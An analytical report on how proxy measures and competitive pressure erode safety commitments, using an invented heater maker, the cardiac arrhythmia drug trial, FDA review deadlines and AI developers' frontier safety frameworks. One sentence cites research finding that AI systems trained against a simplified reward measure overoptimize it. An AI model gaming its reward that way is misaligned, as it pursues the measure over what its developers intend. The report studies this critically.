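# Proxy metrics and the erosion of safety commitments under competitive pressure

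## Safety goals, proxy measures and stated commitments

Organisations that make or run dangerous things usually declare that safety comes first. Day to day, they manage by other quantities, such as a release date, a test score or an injury count, which are easier to observe than safety and often affect pay and promotion. Many also make written commitments about what they will and will not do for safety, which they can weaken when rivals move faster or spend less. Evidence on both problems comes from fields including drug trials, oil refining, spaceflight and AI development. These fields use different vocabularies, so the terms need careful definition.

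An invented company that makes electric room heaters will serve as the example. It promises on its website not to sell a new model until an outside laboratory has run it for 500 hours and found no fire hazard. It pays its product managers a bonus when a model reaches the shops on schedule.

### Goals and proxies

A safety goal is the outcome an organisation says it wants. For the heater company, the goal is few fires in customers' homes, ideally none. Fires are rare and may come years after the sale, so a year without one may mean either that the heaters are safe or that the company was lucky.

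*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats such goals as latent constructs, which cannot be observed directly in data. For example, a school might measure academic success by counting graduations, and a hospital might measure its quality of care by counting readmissions. These counts are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of the goal when they judge or reward work. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses the term in the same way for AI systems, which engineers give an approximate goal because it is easier to measure and seems likely to correlate with the intended one.

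The heater company uses two kinds of proxy. The share of heaters that pass the laboratory's test is an attempt to measure safety. The launch date measures early sales, which the company also wants, and nobody there believes that launching on time makes a heater safer. It still counts as a proxy here because the company uses it in place of the safety goal when deciding who did good work. The difference matters for diagnosis because a flawed safety test can mislead people who are honestly trying to prevent fires, whereas a launch bonus pays people for launching on time without misleading anyone about safety.

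An imperfect proxy need not do harm. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018), a theoretical paper, places every working practice on a plane according to how much it adds to the proxy and how much to the goal. An angle represents how far the goal points away from the proxy. Pursuing only the proxy still advances the goal somewhat when the angle is below 90 degrees, but adds nothing to it at 90 degrees. A manager who cares only about passing the laboratory's test will therefore still fit better thermostats if the test is a decent one. Proxy failure occurs when the proxy improves while the goal is no better served, or is served worse. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the goal once people or systems pursue the measure.

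### Commitments and their neighbours

A safety commitment is an organisation's public statement that it will or will not do something for the sake of safety. It concerns the organisation's own conduct, so the organisation can choose to keep or break it. It differs from a forecast, such as "we expect no fires this winter", which may turn out false even if everybody at the company did everything right. It also differs from an aspiration, such as "we aim to make the safest heaters on the market", which gives a direction without specifying what would count as failing.

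A legal duty binds a company whether or not it has promised anything, and a regulator or court can enforce it. The company cannot release itself from that duty by revising its published policies, as it often can with a voluntary commitment. This is why the report examines how companies loosen their voluntary commitments.

The difference between a commitment and an aspiration is one of degree. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies rewrite their safety policies, ranks wording by strength of obligation. The strongest wording is "must", "will", "commit to" and plain present-tense statements of practice ("we test every heater"). Next come "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". Zhu counts statements from "must" down to "may" as commitments of decreasing strength. This report uses the term a little more narrowly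 and treats an "aim" as an aspiration. Changing a single verb can turn one into the other.

A commitment can be unilateral, meaning that it holds whatever competitors do, or it can include a competitor-contingent clause, which loosens or suspends the promise if rivals do not keep a similar one. For example, the heater company could have added "unless other makers sell untested heaters" to its promise.

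### Competitive pressure and two ways to lose safety

Competitive pressure is the prospect that rivals will take a company's customers, investors or staff if it moves more slowly or spends more on precautions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an AI company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In the extreme case, called a race to the bottom, competition drives every company to keep reducing its precautions. Production pressure is the broader pressure to do more work faster, whether it comes from schedules, costs or rivals, so even a state monopoly with no competitors can face it. Evidence that hurried organisations have accidents therefore does not by itself show that competition causes them.

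Under either kind of pressure, two things can happen that are easy to run together.

In proxy substitution, the stated goal stays the same, but effort shifts to whatever the organisation measures. Suppose the heater company keeps its promise and every model spends its 500 hours at the laboratory. Before that, engineers used to spend a month looking for faults the laboratory does not test for, such as what happens when a child pushes a toy through the grille. Their managers, with a launch bonus at stake, cut the month to a week. The website is unchanged and still accurate, but the heaters may be less safe.

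Commitment erosion is the weakening of the promise itself, in its text, in practice or both. It can happen even in a company with no bonuses or targets. For example, if a rival starts to sell heaters more cheaply without outside tests, the directors might change the company's promise to say that it "will normally seek" a laboratory's opinion. The engineers may go on working as before, at least for a while, and homes may be at no greater risk, but customers have lost an assurance about next year's heaters.

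Substitution can lead to erosion. The laboratory's 500-hour test takes three weeks, and managers notice the lost time but not the fires that the test prevents. If they earn a bonus for launching, the promise to test seems like only a burden. One of them asks for a waiver on a model that differs only slightly from the last, and gets it. After enough waivers, the company no longer does what it promises on its website, and its lawyers reasonably want the text changed to match.

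Managers can also use a proxy to justify the change. If they treat the laboratory's pass rate as though it were safety itself, they can cite a run of perfect scores as a reason to drop the test. Influence may also run in the other direction, since a weaker promise leaves fewer obstacles to launching the product on schedule. This only describes how the two processes could connect, and each link needs its own evidence.

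### What a safety framework is

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These companies run model evaluations, which Bengio and colleagues define as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. A benchmark is a standardised test with a fixed set of tasks, often scored numerically, that is used to compare models. Other evaluations have no fixed tasks. In red-teaming, for example, people act as attackers and look for ways to make a model misbehave.

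A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI set one of its thresholds at the point where a model could meaningfully help a novice create known biological or chemical threats, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models for severe risks.

A safety framework, which combines these elements, is a frontier AI developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The earliest was published in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve companies that had done so.

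The core of a typical framework is a set of if-then commitments. The developer works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, say by helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for the relevant ability. It then tests its models at stated times and tries to draw out the most they can do, since a weaker test would underestimate them. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer commits to protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and restricting what users can get from it. Most companies also promise to hold the model back if the safeguards are not ready. By METR's count, nine of the twelve companies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

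Such a commitment relies on a proxy. Nobody can directly observe how much a model would help a terrorist, so the developer promises to act on a test result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes key risk indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for the level of risk, from key control indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for how well the safeguards work. When a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the developer must bring the matching control indicator up to a required level. If the evaluation does not reveal the ability that should have triggered the safeguards, the framework can fail even though its text is unchanged and the developer has kept every promise.

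Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the law has since made some of them closer to duties. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. A developer may still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, agree to include a changelog with each update that explains how and why the framework changed.

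### Breach, revision and erosion

A breach occurs when a company acts against a promise that is still in force. For example, the heater company sells a model in March that no laboratory has tested, while its website still carries the promise. To show a breach, an outsider needs the wording in force on the day and a reliable record of what the company did. Loose wording can make this impossible. Many AI developers write "may consider" or "as appropriate" at the points that matter most, and Stelling and colleagues argue that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them. If the heater company had promised laboratory tests "where appropriate", an outsider would struggle to show that the March sale broke the promise.

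A company may revise its promise because it has learned something about the hazard or the remedy. For example, the laboratory might discover that every fire hazard it ever caught appeared within the first 100 hours, and that faulty plugs, which the long test run does not cover, start more fires than anything else. The company could then cut the promised run to 100 hours and add a plug test without leaving its customers worse off. AI developers provide for revisions like this in advance. Magic, one of the twelve companies in METR's survey, wrote that it may raise its threshold if public evidence emerges that models above the threshold can spread without significant catastrophic risk. Its board must approve such a change, with advice from outside experts. Microsoft wrote that advances in the science of evaluation may add requirements or remove the need for existing ones.

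A promise erodes when it becomes less binding and nothing learned about the hazard justifies the change. Breaches can lead to erosion. If the company investigates the March sale, admits the fault and recalls the heaters, the promise has arguably kept its force. If nobody at the company treats the sale as a breach and a second one follows, the promise has eroded in practice, although its wording hasn't changed.

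Erosion in the text of a commitment is easier to document. Researchers can compare two dated versions, using a rule to separate substantive changes from stylistic ones. Zhu treats a change as material if it alters at least one of six features of a commitment. The heater company could weaken its promise by changing any of these features.

| Feature that changes | A weaker version of the heater promise |
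|---|---|
| Scope | The laboratory tests only the most powerful models |
| Threshold or trigger | Testing begins only after two customers complain |
| Actor | The company's own staff replace the outside laboratory |
| Strength of obligation | "We will test" becomes "we aim to test" |
| Disclosure | The company keeps the results to itself |
| Consequence | A heater that fails goes on sale with a warning label |

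This kind of comparison can show that a promise has weakened and whether the company disclosed this in its own account of the revision, but not the company's reasons. Zhu states that silence about a change does not imply a motive.

Timing and direction are better guides to the reasons behind a change. A finding that explains a revision should predate it and be available for others to check. New knowledge should also tighten some promises over the years and loosen others, so a long run of changes in one direction needs an explanation. That explanation may be innocent, since a company that began with far too cautious promises would loosen most of them as it learned more. Minutes and internal messages might show whether the directors were discussing a laboratory result or a rival's launch, but outsiders seldom see them. The public record is even thinner for AI frameworks. Stelling and colleagues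 observe that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without changelogs and stated reasons, and Bengio and colleagues report that no standardised external audits of compliance exist.

The awkward case is a company that loosens a promise and says openly that its rivals left it no choice. The company has learned something about the market, but its heaters are as likely to catch fire as before. On the definitions used here, the promise has eroded because it gives customers less assurance against an unchanged hazard. The company may well have been right to loosen the promise, if as the only company to keep it, it would have lost the market to the makers of worse heaters.

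## Why a measure stops tracking its goal once it is pursued

A heater that passes a 500-hour laboratory test is probably safer than one that fails it. But once engineers start designing heaters to pass the test, passing may indicate much less about fire risk. Writers in several fields have noticed this pattern, though their claims about it differ.

### From Ridgway to Strathern

In 1956 the management scholar V. F. Ridgway argued that numerical performance measures have harmful side effects in organisations, whether managers rely on one measure, several, or a composite score. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower, statistical claim that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Such a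 regularity reflects how banks and traders behave when nobody is using it to control them. Once a government does, they have reason to behave differently, and the regularity may disappear.

According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea before Goodhart. Campbell's law states that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the social process it monitors. A ministry that ranks schools by test scores may therefore lose track of how much pupils learn, as Goodhart described, and may also cause them to learn less, which is Campbell's further claim.

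The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in a 1997 critique of the spread of auditing in universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart had described only a tendency, but Strathern's wording, taken literally, means that this always happens.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that are often called Goodhart's law. One of them, regressional Goodhart, arises because most measures mix the true value with some error, so whoever picks the highest scores also tends to pick the ones most inflated by error. This happens even when nobody cheats or changes their behaviour.

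Suppose the heater company audits many thermostat suppliers and buys from the one with the best score. Write the score as M = V + E, where V is the supplier's true quality and E is noise that averages zero and is independent of V. Let both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The average true quality of suppliers who score m is then

E[V | M = m] = mean of V + [var V / (var V + var E)] × (m − mean of V)

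Here E[ ] stands for an average and var for the variance, which measures spread. The fraction in square brackets is the share of the variance in scores due to real differences in quality. It is one half when quality and noise have equal variance. In that case, if the mean quality is 0 and the winning score is 3, the company should expect a true quality of 1.5 and attribute the rest of the score to noise. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the company should expect a true quality of only 0.75.

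A buyer who knows this can discount the score, or pay for a second independent audit and average the two. Averaging halves the variance of the noise, so in the equal-variance case an average score of 3 would mean an expected true quality of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that every inexact measure is subject to this effect to some degree. The effect is fairly mild, though, because expected quality still rises with every extra point. The top-scoring supplier remains the best choice, even though its expected quality is lower than its score. The same arithmetic applies when an AI developer submits the best of many model variants to a leaderboard.

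Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range in which the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose the company's past heaters had casings that ran at 50 to 70 degrees, and the heaters with cooler casings started fewer fires because they had better thermostats. An engineer searches thousands of computer-generated designs for the coolest casing and finds one that runs at 35 degrees because thick padding traps the heat around the wiring, where it could start a fire. The company's data were correct, but they included no heater like this one.

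Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of the problem. In the first, people have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line through data that would curve further out. In the second, the relationship itself differs at the extremes, as when a wind gauge under-reads in winds above its design range.

In causal Goodhart, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the causal path between the measure and the goal. Suppose the heater company notices that models with few complaints also start few fires, because sound construction reduces both. Its managers then make the complaint form longer. Complaints fall, but the wiring has not changed. The managers may have acted honestly, lengthening the form to get better descriptions of faults.

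Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own. In Hanoi in 1902, French colonial officials who feared plague paid a bounty for rats, and later for rat tails alone. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) recounts that people soon saw tailless rats in the city, perhaps because residents had left them alive to breed. Some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, they released the animals, now worthless, and the rat population surged.

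A measure can stop tracking its goal even without a bounty. A supplier who learns that the heater company inspects only the top layer of each crate can put the good thermostats there.

John and colleagues regard the causal and adversarial cases as functionally equivalent, since they differ only in how somebody raises the proxy. The difference still matters to a company choosing a remedy. Penalties for cheating may deter the supplier with the crates, but they do nothing about noise in an audit or an honest mistake about what causes fires.

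### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Medicine offers an unusually clear test of the causal case. Drug trials often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or clinical sign used in place of what patients care about, such as survival. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out the standard medical reasoning that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that they would prevent sudden deaths.

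The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this in 1987. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack six days to two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable heart monitor. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. The trial also tested a third drug, moricizine.

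In 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide, after patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months. Patients on the two drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times the risk of dying from an arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent. A follow-on trial of moricizine also ended early because of excess deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests. The drugs had nevertheless improved the surrogate for survival by suppressing the extra beats, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

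Patients were assigned at random, so noise in the heart-monitor readings and the selection of patients with many extra beats would have affected both groups alike. The drugs must therefore have caused the harm.

Extra heartbeats and sudden death may be correlated in untreated patients partly because heart damage causes both. A drug can suppress the extra beats without repairing the damage, and it can also have other effects on the heart. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease.

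This did not require anyone to game the surrogate, although commercial interests may have played a part in the wider case. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that the case is one of massive sponsorship bias. If he is right, an adversarial mechanism may help explain why doctors trusted the surrogate, but it does not explain why the patients in the trial died.

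One trial is not enough to reject surrogate endpoints in general. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied even this result too broadly, to heart conditions that the trial did not study. The trial does show why somebody has to check the proxy against the goal. Anyone who looked only at the heart monitors would have called the drugs a success. The investigators learned otherwise because they counted deaths and compared them with deaths in a placebo group.

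### Proxy failure as a general theory

John and colleagues argue that all these cases share one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. In their terms, a "regulator" pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting "agents" according to a proxy. At the heater company, the directors are the regulator and the product teams are the agents. The theory doesn't require conscious intent, so it also covers peahens that choose peacocks by their tails and the training of AI systems.

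Regulators can seldom reward a goal directly, because many goals are hard to observe and nobody can foresee every consequence of a rule. Choosing consistently between options also requires some way to rank them, which tends to reduce many considerations to a single scale.

According to John and colleagues, pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not equally serve the goal. At the heater company, fitting better thermostats improves both the laboratory result and safety in the home. Tuning the heater to the temperature of the test room improves only the laboratory result, while checking what happens when a child pushes a toy through the grille improves only safety. If the company rewards test results alone, engineers have reason to do more tuning and less checking.

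Engineers may neglect the checking even when the measure stays accurate. A launch date still accurately records when a heater went on sale, however hard managers pursue it, so Goodhart's law in the strict sense does not apply to the launch bonus. Economists study this diversion of effort in their work on incentive contracts.

The theory predicts pressure towards failure, though other forces may counteract it. The pressure grows when the agents have more at stake. But a regulator that suffers from its own mistakes has reason to correct them. A company, for example, may go bankrupt if its internal targets drift too far from profit. That risk helps keep the targets tied to profit, but it protects safety only to the extent that accidents cost the company money, and do so soon enough for someone to connect them with the target.

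The account's main weakness is its generality. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that complexity makes divergence more likely. They also do not know what a formal model of the unified mechanism would look like. For now, the theory is more useful for identifying where a measure might diverge from its goal than for predicting how far it will diverge.

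In one of the twenty commentaries published with the article, Nonacs objected that some of its examples are not failures once one identifies the right goal. John and colleagues replied that success and failure always depend on whose goal one means. That seems right, and it applies to companies too. A launch bonus can serve the goal of early sales while harming safety by letting fire hazards through.

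Fernández-Dols (2024), in *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, argued against classing proxies as failures or successes, because it is usually impossible to translate an abstract goal with many meanings into a single concrete measure. John and colleagues answered that a worthwhile goal can justify an imperfect approximation. They listed safety among the goals that Fernández-Dols had in mind, but his objection is weaker when a safety goal has a concrete meaning, as with fires in customers' homes, where most people would agree on what counts as a fire.

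In response to commentaries by Watve and by Kapeller and colleagues, John and colleagues added a distinction between open proxy failure, in which the proxy was poor to begin with, and closed proxy failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it worse. If the laboratory's test leaves out plugs, which start many fires, the failure is open, and the company might do well to add plugs to the test and take it just as seriously as before. If engineers tune heaters to the test room, the failure is closed, and a larger bonus for passing will make it worse. A low correlation between test results and fires would not by itself show which kind of failure was occurring.

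Haig suggested in a commentary that vaguer standards may be harder to game, since exact and public criteria show people what to aim at. Manheim includes secrecy among his strategies for designing metrics but warns that it undermines trust and people's sense that a system is fair.

### When pursuing a proxy still helps

Taken literally, Strathern's sentence is too strong, as the supplier example shows. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when pursuing a proxy ends badly, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model the world has several valuable features, the proxy counts only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Maximizing the proxy pushes every feature it omits to its lowest possible level, because any resources still spent on those features could raise the proxy instead.

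Neth uses happiness and beauty as the two features in his example, but the same arithmetic applies to the heater company. Let x be the kind of safety that the laboratory measures and y the kind that nobody measures, so that total safety is x + y. The budget allows any combination for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. The company achieves the most total safety, about 6.64, when x and y are each about 3.32. If it maximizes x alone, it ends with an x of about 4.25 and a y of zero.

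This is harmful if the company started with 3 of each, because total safety falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so pursuing only the proxy is still better than doing nothing.

The outcome also depends on when the company stops raising x. Starting from 2 of each, it can raise x to 4 with resources it was not using, which brings total safety to 6. After that, each further shift toward x lowers y by more than it raises x, so the total falls. Neth recommends stopping once things start to get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This works only if someone can detect the decline, which may take years when accidents are rare.

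A firm minimum for the neglected feature would also help. If the company could not let y fall below 2, it would end with a total of 6 even if it pursued only x. But it is hard to enforce a minimum for something nobody measures. A rule might instead protect the work that produces the feature, such as the month engineers spend looking for untested faults.

Neth's general condition for harm is that some feature the measure neglects is now above its minimum, and that letting it fall to that minimum would leave things worse than they are today, whatever else improved. Much safety work probably meets this condition, since few gains on a laboratory test would make up for abandoning every other check. But the result concerns the long run and does not show how soon the harm would arrive. The model also leaves out uncertainty and people who game the measure. Neth cites some evidence for the rise and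 fall outside toy examples. Gao and colleagues (2023) found similar curves when they trained AI systems against a simplified measure of reward.

Regulators can also revise a proxy as people learn to exploit it. John and colleagues give the example of medicines in the twentieth century, when drug companies kept finding ways around the rules and regulators kept changing them. They judge that medicines still became much safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure. This long trend has many possible causes, so it is weak evidence about any particular target.

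Better evidence comes from quotas for women in politics. The number of women in office is a proxy for women's influence, which is much harder to measure. India reserved a third of village-council leadership posts for women and chose the villages at random, which allowed a fair comparison. In a 2004 study, Chattopadhyay and Duflo found that councils with reserved posts invested more in the public works that women had asked for, so pursuing the proxy also advanced the goal. John and colleagues cite this study in defence of quotas.

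One likely reason is that a village could meet the target only by giving a woman a post with real power over spending, although her husband might still have made some of the decisions. The commentator Szocik objected that quotas tend to help a small, unrepresentative part of a disadvantaged group and can create an illusion of success. John and colleagues accepted that such an illusion could make a quota fail in the closed sense. But they thought most of Szocik's examples showed only that quotas are incomplete, which may be a reason to apply them more widely.

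## How measured work crowds out safety work

The heater company's launch bonus draws engineers away from looking for faults, even though everyone records the launch date honestly. The management scholar Steven Kerr described many such arrangements in his 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. He observed that universities hope for good teaching but promote professors for their publications. A professor who skimps on lectures to finish a paper breaks no rule and misleads nobody. Kerr also noted that coaches want teamwork, but a college basketball player who passes instead of shooting has poor scoring statistics and is less likely to turn professional. He partly blamed managers' fondness for objective criteria, which leads them to reward what they can see and count.

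*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) disputed that this was folly, arguing that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals and under some conditions need to reward one while hoping for the other. A university might sensibly reward research and hope for good teaching if its lecturers care about teaching anyway but would do little research without a reward. This works only if the reward does not draw too much effort away from teaching, and judging how much is too much requires a model of how people divide their effort.

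### The multitask model

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker with several tasks. Economists had mostly modelled a worker with a single task, for whom the main drawback of incentive pay is less certain income. Those earlier models could not easily explain why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage. One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

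An engineer at the heater company divides the day between preparing a new model for launch and checking for faults that the laboratory does not test for. The company benefits from both. It cannot observe effort directly, so it pays a fixed salary plus a bonus tied to whatever it can measure. The launch date is a good measure of launch work, but the company has no usable measure of checking.

Work also tires the engineer and takes up evenings, and each extra hour is a greater strain than the one before. A sensible engineer does more of each task until the reward for one more hour only just makes up for the strain. The two tasks compete because an hour spent on the launch tires the engineer and makes the next hour of checking harder. A larger launch bonus therefore reduces checking, even if the engineer cares about safety as much as before.

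Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus. Otherwise, nobody on a fixed salary would check anything.

In an invented example, an engineer spends s hours a day on launch work and q hours on checking. One more hour of launch work has a personal cost to the engineer of 10s + 5q − 60 dollars, and one more hour of checking has a personal cost of 10q + 5s − 60 dollars. A negative cost means the engineer would gladly do the extra hour unpaid. With no bonus, the engineer spends four hours on each task, the point where both costs reach zero. An hour of launch work is worth $30 to the company, and an hour of checking is worth $60.

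| Bonus per hour of launch work | Launch hours | Checking hours | Value to the company, before pay | Added personal cost to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $360 | $0 |
| $30 | 8 | 2 | $360 | $60 |
| $60 | 12 | 0 | $360 | $240 |

The $30 bonus doubles launch work, but the company gains nothing overall because the lost checking was worth exactly as much as the extra launch work. The engineer is also more tired and will expect compensation for the longer day. A manager who looked only at launches would still consider the bonus a great success.

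Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus when one task cannot be measured at all:

best bonus = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of an extra hour of launch work and of checking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how fast the personal cost of an extra hour rises as the engineer does more of the same task, and C₁₂ shows how fast it rises with time spent on the other task. r is the engineer's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the launch measure. In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 10, C₁₂ is 5 and there is no noise, so the best bonus is 30 − 60 × ½, or zero. If an hour of checking were worth only $30, the best bonus would be $15. If it were worth more than $60, the best bonus would be negative, so the company would do better to penalise speed. When there is noise, any positive bonus should be smaller, because the engineer wants compensation for uncertain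 pay.

If the engineer cares only about total hours worked, both tasks get done only when an extra hour of each earns the same reward. Checking earns no bonus, so even a tiny launch bonus would move every hour to launch work. On a flat salary, the engineer doesn't mind how the hours are split and will follow the manager's wishes. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in this case, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk, provided the job is worthless without the unmeasured task.

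Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, though delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. Commercial construction contracts often reward it, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality. They also cite research on electronics firms, which found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives was how hard it was to measure individual sales. These patterns fit the theory, but neither concerns safety, and other explanations are possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede one for home renovation, where customers often change the design midway, which would nullify a clause about timing.

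In the model, a company that wants both speed and safety should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the harder-to-measure tasks in another. The heater company could pay its launch team a bonus and keep a separate team of checkers on a flat salary. It would also have to let the checkers delay a launch, or their findings would have little effect.

A launch bonus crowds out safety checks only if the two tasks compete. If launch work makes checking easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus increases the effort spent on both. For example, an engineer who automates the test bench to save time may then be able to run extra checks in minutes.

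The best bonus for the company may not be the best for its customers, because B₂ is what checking is worth to the company. If the company pays for few of the fires its heaters cause, it might value an hour of checking at $20, and the formula would recommend a launch bonus of $20. The managers would be making no mistake from the company's point of view, but households would bear the loss.

### Deadlines at the Food and Drug Administration

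Drug review in the United States comes close to the model's setting. For decades the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no time limits on applications for new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees that fund reviews. *Great Trees Require Strong Roots* (Deshmukh, 2023) traces the law to worries during the AIDS crisis that a staff shortage was delaying reviews. In return for the fees, the FDA had to finish nine in ten reviews on time. The limit was 12 months for a standard drug, reduced to 10 after 1997, and six months for a "priority" drug, one that fills a gap in treatment or significantly improves on existing drugs.

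*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) argues that missed deadlines are easy to see, and that missing too many could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees. The harm from a poor decision is uncertain, poorly measured and slow to appear, if it appears at all. The imbalance is the same as in the model, except that the reward goes to the agency's budget rather than to individual reviewers.

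The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 new drugs the agency approved between 1950 and 2008, and estimated the chance of approval in each month for drugs still under review. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, that chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law. For standard drugs, a peak appeared at month 12 and moved to month 10 when the limit changed, which is hard to explain without the deadline.

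It is harder to tell whether the rush led to worse decisions. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The FDA said that it could not reproduce the numbers, and in July 2008 Carpenter published corrected ones, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 were later withdrawn or given a "black box" warning, a prominent notice of serious risk on the label, compared with 5% of the other 226 drugs. The original paper had given 14% and 3%.

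Carpenter admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had also missed many. A few warnings can greatly affect the comparison because the corrected percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other.

The FDA also disputed the significance of approvals near a deadline. Fierce Pharma reported in *On-deadline drug data disputed* that the agency's Douglas Throckmorton said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, such timing would be normal and would be little evidence of haste. But only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected count fell near a deadline, so the two sides seem to have been counting differently.

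In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question with 337 drugs, comparing those approved in the two months before the deadline with the rest. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for the drugs approved just before the deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Companies were also somewhat more likely to stop selling some forms of these drugs, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that reviewers may have cut short the last stage of the review, when they settle the label and plan how to manage known risks.

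Hard cases could produce the same pattern even if reviewers never rushed. If reviewers approve simple drugs early and argue over doubtful ones until time runs out, the late approvals will have worse records however carefully the FDA reviews them. The 2012 study adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, how many drugs already treated the disease and the company's experience. It also matched late approvals with drugs approved at a comparable stage of review before the law, and found similar results. These checks answer part of the objection, but reviewers know things about a drug's weak points that no such list of variables would include.

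Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*, saying that its data contained clear errors and that it left out obvious confounding variables. After they corrected both, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already answered the 2008 paper in a letter, so their review was hardly neutral, but Carpenter also had a position to defend. With so few withdrawals and warnings, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance, and a few misclassified drugs could make an effect appear where there was none.

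The outcomes are also imperfect measures of safety. A regulator withdraws a drug only after somebody has noticed the harm, so the withdrawal rate reflects both how well the authorities reviewed drugs and how well they monitor them. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, found no change over time in the share later withdrawn. That result could mean that review and monitoring both stayed the same, or that changes in one masked changes in the other.

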